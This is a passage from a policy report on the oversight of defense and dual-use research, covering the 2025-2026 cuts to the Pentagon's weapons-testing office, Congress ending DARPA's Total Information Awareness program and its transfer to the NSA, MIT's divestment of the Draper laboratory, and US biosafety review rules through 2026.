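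The result also depends on where the trials took place. Suppose a model recognizes 95 percent of trucks in the desert and 60 percent in a snowy forest. If nine-tenths of the trials are in the desert, its overall score is 91.5 percent, but a unit that uses it in the forest will get 60 percent. Good testers would report the two figures separately, but they can do so only if they have tested in a forest. An enemy will also look for disguises that appear in neither the training data nor the trials.

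AI worsens an existing problem, because older weapons also change. The F-35 fighter, which DOT&E has followed through years of testing, receives regular software updates. A sensible arrangement would be to test a model before use, test it again after every substantial update, and examine records of its performance in the field. For that, DOT&E would need a permanent staff with the right skills and steady access to data.

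### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian positions, 20 of them vacant, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He also ended its contractor support within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber team had nine of its original ten positions, while the land warfare team had five of 19. The reorganization also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, Scanlon reported. That directorate would have been a natural place for work on AI.

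DOT&E now oversees far fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some programs left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Members of Congress found the timing odd, and a later letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained that DOT&E had removed 94 programs two days after the Pentagon reported 251 on August 5, 2025. The Army's new XM7 rifle stayed on the list only for live-fire tests, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. DOT&E, which Congress created partly because of the M16 rifle, therefore no longer oversees the XM7's operational testing.

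GAO reported on the cuts on June 30, 2026. Action officers told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that there were gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. The end of a support contract had cut off access to test data for about two months, and the staff had less space for classified work. They said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

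Much of this evidence comes from employees who would benefit from a larger office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. But the staffing figures support the employees' account, and an office with fewer testers is less likely to find such a fault.

The fiscal 2027 budget request would deepen the cuts. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

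| Budget line | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational test and evaluation | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The request also includes $9 million for live-fire testing under another Pentagon office, so a small part of the reduction may be a transfer. The budget line that falls to zero had paid for modernizing test methods, among other things, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million and nearly 500 times the request for the test office. Most of that money would come from outside the annual appropriations process.

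### Speed against scrutiny

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader case for speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon that arrives years late also endangers troops. Major programs are now expected to take about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 in 2019, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article on GAO's work.

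The delays are real, but DOT&E probably causes few of them. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments found no undue delay or expense from its testing. The charge of duplication is stronger, because the services already run the trials. But their testers answer to commanders who often want the weapon, and in 2000 the Navy's testers passed an aircraft that DOT&E did not. Achieving the promised saving would also have meant cutting most of the $349 million the office's account received in 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization.

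Some people in the Pentagon suspected another motive. Sources told Defense News that the cuts came partly because the office planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile defense system (Albon, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, 2025). Hegseth ordered the cuts a week after Trump announced plans for the system. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome", and no public document shows whether that is true.

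Members of both parties objected. Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the decision "surprising". In the 2026 spending bill, House and Senate negotiators provided $336 million for test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested (Capaccio, *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*). They also told Hegseth to report on the effects of the cuts within two months of the bill becoming law. The 2026 authorization act required him to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

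Congress protected DOT&E's budget for a year but did not get the staff back. The demand for a report was not legally binding, and the report was overdue by May 2026. By then the Pentagon had also asked for two-thirds less money for 2027, and the authorization act leaves room to argue about how much is enough.

### Hiding the reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a government access card to reach the collection. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. AI does make combining such facts easier, but the reports were unclassified, and the office can already put sensitive findings in a classified version.

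POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified report and requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. It also found that many of the files still opened on August 17 for anyone who knew the address, and it republished them. Foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to save copies, so removing the links protected very little and mainly inconvenienced journalists, researchers and the public.

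The Pentagon had tried to restrict the reports before. In the 2000s it kept at least one annual report off its website, although people could still request a printed copy. Thomas Christie, a former director, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie favored putting the reports back online. Under President Biden, the Pentagon moved to restrict the reports again but gave up after a public backlash.

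On August 12 Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts, and gave him two weeks to answer 26 questions. The House had passed its 2027 authorization bill in July, with a section on the office's deputy directors, but the Senate's version did not reach the floor. According to POGO, the two chambers had not negotiated a final text by September 18.

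## Total Information Awareness: Congress closes a DARPA program

DOT&E normally sees a technology only after a service has turned it into a weapon. In 2003 Congress closed Total Information Awareness (TIA), a DARPA program, while it was still at the research stage. DARPA wanted software that could search huge collections of records for signs of a coming terrorist attack. Congress ended the funding within a year of the first public outcry, but parts of the work continued at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

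### Looking for terrorists in ordinary records

John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, was developing early-warning software as a DARPA contractor at the time of the September 11, 2001, attacks. Five weeks later he asked DARPA's director, Tony Tether, to back a much larger effort he called "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism," according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). In January 2002 DARPA created the Information Awareness Office and put Poindexter in charge. He had planned to keep the program secret, but it went ahead in the open, which helped attract new ideas.

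The hijackers had trained as pilots, paid cash for late one-way tickets and received money from abroad. Each act was legal, but together they might have looked suspicious to someone who could see all the records. Poindexter's office wanted to find such combinations before an attack, as the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains. Analysts would imagine an attack and work backward to the steps it required, such as getting visas, renting vehicles and buying chemicals. Software would search for people whose records matched the pattern, and investigators would then look into them by ordinary legal means. Private companies held most of the records, which might have covered the daily lives of most Americans.

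DARPA also paid for research on hiding identities. The main idea, "selective revelation," put a barrier between the analyst and the data. If an analyst asked whether anyone in a city had rented a truck and bought a large amount of fertilizer in the same week, the system might answer only that four people had, and withhold their names until the analyst got further permission. The Palo Alto Research Center was developing a "privacy appliance" to do this. It would block series of questions that could identify an ordinary citizen, show names only to authorized users, and keep an audit trail that nobody could alter.

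This research still had hard problems to solve. The National Research Council points out that protecting each database separately does not protect people once someone merges the databases, and TIA depended on combining data from many sources.

A search for terrorists in a large database could also flag many more innocent people than terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, written in March 2003, gives the example of a database of a million records, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists. If the software flagged 30 percent of the terrorists and, by mistake, 30 percent of everyone else, investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or about 200 people for each one. The example understates what good software could do, since flagging both groups at the same rate is no better than picking names at random.

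A much better tool might flag 90 percent of the terrorists and only 1 percent of everyone else. In the same database it would flag 4,500 terrorists and 9,950 innocent people, a number investigators could probably manage. But if the tool searched the records of all of the roughly 290 million Americans for the same 5,000 terrorists, it would flag about 2.9 million innocent people, more than 600 for each terrorist it found. Computer scientists who wrote to the Senate in January 2003 gave a similar figure, 3 million false alarms a year.

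DARPA replied that it would narrow its searches in stages and flag people only after several checks. That would help a great deal if the checks' errors were independent, but much less if they all relied on the same wrong address or the same confusion between two people who shared a name.

### Sixteen projects and several price tags

The Information Awareness Office managed 16 projects, some of which DARPA had started years before the September 11 attacks. The Congressional Research Service sorted all 16 by purpose.

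| Purpose | Projects | Requested for fiscal 2003 ($ millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data mining and analysis | Human Identification at a Distance (by face or walk); Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (connections among people, places and events); Genisys (searching many databases together); Bio-surveillance (signs of a germ attack in health data) | 53.0 |
| Translation and speech | Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization; Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text; Multispeaker Environments; Global Autonomous Language Exploitation; Babylon; Communicator | 35.5 |
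| Protecting military information | DefenseNet; Mis-Information Detection and Generation | 9.5 |
| Tools for decision makers | Genoa and Genoa II (joint analysis by people and machines); Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment; Rapid Analytic Wargaming; the TIA system itself | 39.5 |
| Total | | 137.5 |

Much of this was AI research, including work on recognizing faces, understanding speech and translating text.

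Estimates of the program's cost differed because they covered different things. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, said that TIA would cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, but that paid only for joining the separate tools into one prototype. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, included the related projects and got $112 million for the year and $240 million for fiscal 2001 to 2003. Everything the office managed came to $317 million over the same three years.

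Aldridge's figure was accurate but left out most of the technology in dispute. DARPA's budget papers listed at least eight of the office's projects as parts of the planned system, and Tether told congressional staff that all of the office's money counted as TIA money. Members of Congress could easily have missed the program before the controversy, since neither of the annual defense acts for fiscal 2003 named it.

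### From a newspaper column to a funding ban

Technology journalists had already written about TIA when William Safire, a conservative columnist for The New York Times, attacked it on November 14, 2002, as a "far-out Orwellian scenario." Safire also reminded readers that Poindexter had overseen secret missile sales to Iran in the 1980s, the proceeds of which went to rebels in Nicaragua. Poindexter was convicted of several felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions the next year. After the column appeared, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred Poindexter from speaking in public, so the person who knew the program best could not publicly explain it.

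Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed restricting the program through an amendment to a large spending bill. The Senate adopted the amendment unanimously on January 23, 2003, according to the ACLU's *Sign-on Letter to Attorney General Ashcroft* (2003). On February 7, while House and Senate negotiators were still working on the bill, the Pentagon announced two oversight boards of its own. Aldridge would chair a board of senior officials. The other board, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, would consist of outside experts led by Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission.

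Route Fifty's *Congress will watch TIA watch for terrorists* described the boards as part of an effort to sidestep Wyden's demand for oversight by Congress. The effort failed, and the negotiators kept the amendment, but they gave the Pentagon 90 days instead of 60 to report. They also clarified that agencies could use the tools inside the United States on people who were not "U.S. persons," a legal term for citizens and permanent residents.

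The Wyden amendment required the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence to report jointly on TIA by May 20, 2003. They had to set out spending plans and target dates, judge whether the system was likely to work and assess its effects on privacy. Without a report, funding would stop unless the president certified that reporting was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The Pentagon also needed specific approval and money from Congress before it could deploy any component or transfer it to another agency, except for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against non-U.S. persons.

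The amendment did not halt development, although the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had announced that it would do so for 90 days. By March DARPA had committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million for the prototype.

DARPA released its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on the due date. It changed "Total" in the program's name to "Terrorism" because the old name had given some people the impression that the government would compile dossiers on citizens. DARPA said its tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government had legally obtained. It recommended no changes in the law and promised a legal review before any agency used the tools. It also conceded that applying them to data about Americans would raise "significant" privacy issues.

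An appendix to the report listed a project called Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. In late July The New York Times revealed that Poindexter's office was studying a market in which terrorism analysts could bet on likely attacks. Many people found it repellent to bet on deaths, though economists had a reasonable case for the idea, since such markets can predict prices and sometimes elections. Less than two weeks after the article, the Pentagon forced Poindexter to resign. Wyden said the discovery gave him more reason to keep pressing for an end to TIA, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*.

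On September 24, House and Senate negotiators agreed to end funding for TIA and abolish the Information Awareness Office. The House passed the bill that day, and the Senate passed it the next day, 95 to 0.

### What the exception allowed

The ban, Section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004, looks very hard to evade. It covered money from "this or any other Act," whereas the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 covered money from only one act. It also covered successor programs, programs at other agencies and the individual components that DARPA had developed.

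But the same section authorized a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" and exempted it from the ban. The exemption was public, but a classified annex described the program, and the money came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, whose budget was also secret.

Agencies could deploy these tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence work done wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. This gave citizens some protection but did little for permanent residents. The limit covered deployment but not research, so engineers could keep developing a tool that would work equally well on anyone's records.

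Wyden defended the exception. He said that restricting the work to foreign intelligence meant the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans "on American soil." His own amendment in February had contained a similar exception, so Congress had left room for this kind of transfer from the start.

### Where the work went

Eight of the office's less controversial programs stayed at DARPA under other managers. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* lists them as the germ-attack project, two wargaming projects and five language projects, for which DARPA had requested $51.2 million in fiscal 2004. A Georgia Tech project that tried to identify people by how they walked lost its funding.

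Other parts went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research unit at NSA headquarters. In *TIA Lives On*, a National Journal article, Harris (2006) reported that TIA had stopped "in name only." A $19 million contract paid the consulting firm Hicks & Associates to build the prototype that would join the separate tools. The prototype was now called "Basketball," according to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*. A second contract, worth $3.7 million, paid the contractor SAIC for Genoa II, now called "Topsail."

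ARDA also took over the network on which agencies had been testing the tools. By August 2003 it had 320 users and 23 "nodes," the connected computers in the agencies' offices. The network had already been used for real investigations, including a Pentagon effort to find links among people named in interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. Government Executive reported that ARDA renamed it the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration but kept its schedule of experiments.

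The evidence for the move is good, though much of it comes from one reporter. Shane Harris wrote both the National Journal article and the longer account in Government Executive, using documents and interviews with former officials, many of them unnamed. The National Research Council relied on his article when it described the transfer in 2008, so its account doesn't independently confirm his. But two unnamed officials told Newsweek that the core of TIA survived as Topsail, in a passage quoted by SourceWatch. Lewis Shepherd, a manager at the Defense Intelligence Agency, also praised the renamed network on the record for bringing together analysts from different agencies.

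What the NSA did with the tools is much less certain. The agency had been monitoring some Americans' international communications without court orders since October 2001, before Poindexter's office existed. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, thought the tools could be useful for that surveillance but did not know whether the NSA used them for it. Two former officials said the NSA had tried TIA tools earlier, and one said the tools crashed when researchers ran them on the agency's own data.

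ARDA might well have done similar research without help from Congress. In September 2002, a year before the ban, it had awarded $64 million in contracts for a program called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, and at least six of TIA's contractors also worked on that program. The two contracts known to have moved were worth only $22.7 million together, compared with the $317 million the Information Awareness Office had managed, but one of them paid for the prototype that integrated the whole system.

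After the move, ARDA dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to develop privacy protections and abandoned the audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users. The Palo Alto center stopped work on the privacy appliance when its funding ended. In 2008 the National Research Council wrote that no prototype had become public and none was likely to appear soon.

### Advice after the fact

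Rumsfeld told the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee to continue its work after Congress had closed the program it was meant to examine. One of its eight members, John Marsh, called TIA "just the tip of the iceberg" in Government Executive's *Pentagon panelists want to study entire privacy 'iceberg'* (2003). The committee heard more than 60 witnesses and sent its report to Rumsfeld in March 2004, but the public did not see it until May.

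The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends." The committee thought data mining was vital to fighting terrorism, but compared its unchecked use on innocent Americans to the general searches that the Bill of Rights was written to prevent. It also noted that the exception's wording meant TIA-like work might be continuing.

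The panel made 12 recommendations. An agency head would have to make a written finding before starting most data mining that involved Americans, and the Pentagon would appoint a senior privacy officer and consult outside advisers. *Privacy* (Stevens, 2004) also lists a single legal framework for the whole government, oversight by judges and Congress, and more research on accuracy and privacy. According to CBS News, the proposed restrictions would not have covered data on foreign suspects or overseas intelligence. They would therefore not have applied to much of the work that had moved to ARDA.

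Two House subcommittees held a hearing on the recommendations in August 2004, but little changed. Minow later said in NPR's *Safeguarding Privacy While Mining Data* that the government had largely ignored the report. Cate (2008) cites a 2004 audit in *Government Data Mining* that found 122 federal efforts, running or planned, to search personal data for patterns, and writes that most government data mining still took place in a "legal vacuum." Cate had been the committee's counsel and had an interest in its proposals, but the count came from the auditors.

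The National Research Council's study panel, co-chaired by former defense secretary William Perry, was more skeptical about the technology. Data mining works for detecting credit card fraud because companies have well-organized records and constantly learn from their mistakes. Finding terrorists is far harder, and Dark Reading's *Counterterrorist Data Mining Needs Privacy Protection* quotes the panel's conclusion that identifying them automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal." A data mining tool might still help an analyst decide where to look.

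The panel called for scientific tests of whether a program works, a check against the law and the country's values, and independent oversight with records of every search. It argued that agencies should consider privacy before serious research begins. Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008) reports that the panel examined only unclassified programs, so it did not review the classified programs that parts of TIA had moved into. Its members still considered their findings applicable to classified work.

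### What Congress won and what it lost

Congress's vote in September 2003 ended DARPA's program. The Pentagon plainly meant to continue it, having requested $169.2 million for the projects of Poindexter's office in fiscal 2004, an increase of almost a quarter, and lobbied against even a reporting requirement. Congress's effect is therefore clearer here than in the ban on low-yield warheads, where officials had no immediate plans for the research. Congress also stopped the office before it could connect its tools to Americans' commercial records.

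The ACLU joined conservative groups such as the Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform in opposing the program, and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend something called Total Information Awareness. This kind of pressure is very effective at ending a program, but less suited to writing an exception or checking, two years later, what an agency has done with it.

As soon as Congress closed the office, David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it a good first step but warned in IEEE Spectrum that it "drives them underground," referring to the government's data-mining projects. Five years later, the National Research Council largely agreed, writing that Congress had pushed the work out of public view, cut off the privacy research and weakened the public debate. Its claim that the work had also escaped earlier legal restrictions is slightly overstated, since Section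 8131 still limited where agencies could use the tools.

Some members of Congress knew about the transferred work because they had written the classified annex, and the intelligence committees could ask about it. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On* reports that Wyden questioned senior intelligence officials about the program at a Senate hearing in February 2006. But the privacy groups, journalists and outside computer scientists who had done most of the effective criticism in 2002 and 2003 could no longer see the work. In the terms used for the other cases, TIA was partly stopped and partly displaced, and the displaced work lost its safeguards.

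TIA's researchers blamed DARPA's public relations. David Jensen, a computer scientist who worked on one of the projects, said in Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* that the agency "did a rotten job at communicating." Brian Sharkey of Hicks & Associates said that nobody on the project was mining data on US citizens. The advisory committee partly agreed with the complaint and wrote that DARPA had "stumbled badly" in handling the program.

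Better publicity might have saved some projects, especially the privacy research, but the critics' objections did not rest only on misunderstanding. In a speech in August 2002, Poindexter said that the government needed to mine "the transaction space" to find terrorists. The Congressional Research Service reported that tests at an Army site used data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already legally hold, which is hard to reconcile with Sharkey's assurance. Speaking for the ACLU, Stanley (2003) told the advisory committee in *Statement of Jay Stanley* that much of the confusion came from the government's "constantly changing explanations." According to Ramasastry (2004), in *The Safeguards Needed for Government Data Mining*, the Pentagon's inspector general found in December 2003 that DARPA had not adequately considered privacy.

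Nobody outside the government can say how valuable the lost research was. DARPA planned to evaluate the tools but never published any results. Popp said the tools had found useful links in the Guantánamo interrogations, but he had helped run the program. The privacy work was so new that its failure would prove little. One Genisys contractor said his project was four months old when Congress voted.

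The episode also taught research managers the awkward lesson that openness could endanger a program. Congress closed Poindexter's program after he published his plans, while the NSA's surveillance stayed secret until 2005. One former official told Harris that Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, had avoided being linked with TIA because the attention might lead people to ask what his own agency was doing.

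Instead of closing the program, Congress could have removed the foreign intelligence exception from the Wyden amendment, which already gave it a say over most transfers and deployments. It could at least have required any agency that received a component to keep the audit trail and report to the intelligence committees. K. A. Taipale, a legal scholar whom the National Research Council quotes, argued for keeping the research in one place where Congress and the public could set rules for it. This approach would have required Congress to fund technology that many members disliked and to trust a later Congress to refuse its use at home, an issue that came up again in the 2026 disputes over AI and domestic surveillance.

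## Review by universities and research institutions

A university can turn down military research without federal approval, whereas closing TIA took a vote in both houses of Congress. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) faced that choice in 1969. It ran two laboratories mainly for the armed services, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, which together accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million it spent on research that year, according to Time's *Universities*.

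### MIT and the missile guidance laboratory

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. By the 1960s it was designing guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris nuclear missile and for the Apollo moon missions. On March 4, 1969, MIT faculty and students opposed to the Vietnam War organized a research stoppage. They wanted science to turn from military technology to social and environmental problems (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, *In the Public Interest*, 2002).

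MIT's president, Howard Johnson, gave the question to a panel of 22 people he had picked from every side of the dispute, including student radicals, laboratory staff and the linguist Noam Chomsky. William Pounds, the dean of the management school, chaired it. In an MIT interview (*William F. Pounds*, 2009), he recalled that the panel met all day for 36 days and put a transcript in every MIT library the day after each meeting.

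The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but have them take on more civilian projects, work more closely with the campus and reduce secrecy. It also recommended that a standing committee review their programs and that the laboratories refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency.

Pounds said the members agreed to keep the laboratories for almost opposite reasons. Some thought the work served the country. Others thought it was evil but feared that it would otherwise go on "under the cover of darkness somewhere," with less supervision.

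The members disagreed more about individual projects. They all judged the Poseidon missile, the successor to Polaris, improper for a university because it had moved beyond basic research. But Time reported that they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority thought such aircraft could speed travel between cities, while Chomsky argued that governments would mainly use them for "repressing domestic insurgency."

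In October 1969, a month before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, Johnson announced that MIT would not renew the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1969) reports that Draper challenged the new policy and retired as director. The executive committee of MIT's governing board then barred new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons."

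The plan to redirect the laboratory depended on finding funding for civilian work. Johnson had warned that MIT might have to cut ties with the laboratories if no funding was found. Pounds recalled that Draper felt he could not do the work properly without some manufacturing, installation and testing, which the panel had ruled out. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory because the institute could not run it under the board's restriction. The laboratory took Draper's name that year and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1973.

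The missile work continued at Draper Laboratory. "As far as I could tell, things went on almost just the same," Pounds said, with MIT people on the new board and MIT students still working in the laboratory. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that nuclear guidance systems dominated the laboratory's priorities in 1980. Draper later became the guidance integrator for the Navy's Trident II missile. The research had therefore moved rather than ended, as the panel's antiwar members had feared.

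MIT gave up control of Draper so that it would no longer be responsible for the laboratory. After that, students and professors who objected to a contract could no longer take the matter to MIT's president, and MIT's standing committee had no say over what was now a separate corporation. The Navy could still supervise Draper as its customer, and Congress could still cut the missile budget.

Chan and colleagues found that MIT's provost had approved no exceptions since 1975 to the policy against classified and other restricted research on campus. The policy was easier to keep because researchers could do secret work elsewhere. According to MIT News, a later MIT committee found that Reagan's missile-defense program paid for a small share of campus research but a large share of Lincoln Laboratory's. In 2002 Chan and colleagues recommended closer ties with Draper, partly so that professors could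 do classified work there.

### From the Fink report to the bird flu papers

Biologists have built a much more elaborate system for reviewing dual-use research, which mostly covers civilian science. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that an added gene had made mousepox deadly even to some vaccinated animals. The next year a team in New York announced it had built infectious poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Both teams had published methods that a weapons program might use, though neither was working on weapons.

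In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink, an MIT geneticist, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report named seven kinds of "experiments of concern," such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. The committee wanted university biosafety committees, which already reviewed genetic engineering, to examine such experiments before they began. It also proposed a national board to give general guidance and handle hard cases. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year, but the board had only advisory powers.

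The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how the researchers voluntarily halted their experiments for about a year.

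In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish a revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. Fouchier had explained that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air, and members also thought the data might help countries watch for dangerous mutations in the wild. One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that it had arranged the meeting in a way that favored publication.

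The board may well have been right to change its mind when the evidence changed, but it was deciding what to publish about viruses that already existed in two laboratories. A reviewer could have asked for a safer experiment years earlier, when NIH approved the grants.

### Lists, committees and a framework

The government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in the same week as the board's second vote. The policy required federal agencies to review the life sciences projects they funded. Agencies first checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and H5N1. If it did, they checked whether it was likely to produce any of seven listed effects. If it met both conditions, they judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm.

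A companion policy in 2014 gave universities the same task. Scientists who worked with a listed agent had to notify their university, whose review committee assessed the project and reported its findings to the funding agency. Institutions that failed to comply could lose federal money. A White House official argued that scientists know their own work best and that new concerns may arise after the government's review (Medical Xpress, 2014).

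Neither policy was designed for the rarer experiments that might create a new pandemic virus. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens." Under this framework, NIH referred a proposal to a panel of department officials if it reasonably expected the work to create such a pathogen.

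In May 2024 the White House merged these rules into one policy that covered many more agents, and gave universities a year to prepare. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted that the policy was still narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before.

The 2024 policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research," work that makes a biological agent more harmful. By September the deadlines had passed without a new policy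 (Reason, 2025), and the new policy eventually arrived more than ten months late.

| Policy | What brought a project under review | Who reviewed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same agents and effects | A university committee, then the agency |
| 2017 | A likely enhanced pandemic pathogen | A panel of health department officials |
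| 2024 | A longer list of agents, or a likely pandemic pathogen | A university committee, then the agency and sometimes its department |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | A university committee, then a single national body |

### What is in force now

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated July 20 and published on July 28, sets the current rules and replaces all four earlier policies.

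The new policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as work that could do serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. "Potential" gain-of-function research, which might lead to such an outcome, can receive money after review. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern.

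Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences, which is only partly true. The government dropped the list of pathogens, but the policy's seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. A reviewer still begins with a list, now of outcomes, and then has to decide how bad the consequences might be.

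A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. If it might, a university committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest helps prepare an analysis of the risks and benefits. A single national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Scientists who find that they have produced a banned outcome must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report one, they and their university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

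The policy calls the national body an "independent third party," but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members will be publicly named and must have no conflicts of interest. These protections are useful, but the body would be more independent if someone other than the funders appointed it.

Most of this system is very new. The national body was due by October 18, 2026, and the agencies' instructions by November 17. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects NIH has already flagged will stay paused until NIH's own instructions are ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still advised researchers to watch for instructions. At that point the prohibition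 existed, but scientists had no working way to get a doubtful project approved.

The policy largely leaves out AI. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent without falling under the ban, unless the work involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government will monitor this field but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects. Restricting work at the production stage makes sense when making the agent is the hard part, but it offers much less protection if a weapons program lacks only the design, because anyone can copy the design file before a reviewer sees it.

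### How many projects the reviews found

In 2014 an NIH official said the government had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 listed agents and found that only a handful needed special attention, according to Medical Xpress. Under the 2017 framework, the health department had reviewed only three proposals by early 2023.

These small numbers could mean that dangerous experiments are rare, or that the rules missed them. GAO examined the 2017 framework in January 2023 and found reason to suspect that the rules missed some. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create an enhanced pathogen, but the department had given them no standard for judging this. GAO also found that the department had told researchers and the public too little about how its reviews worked.

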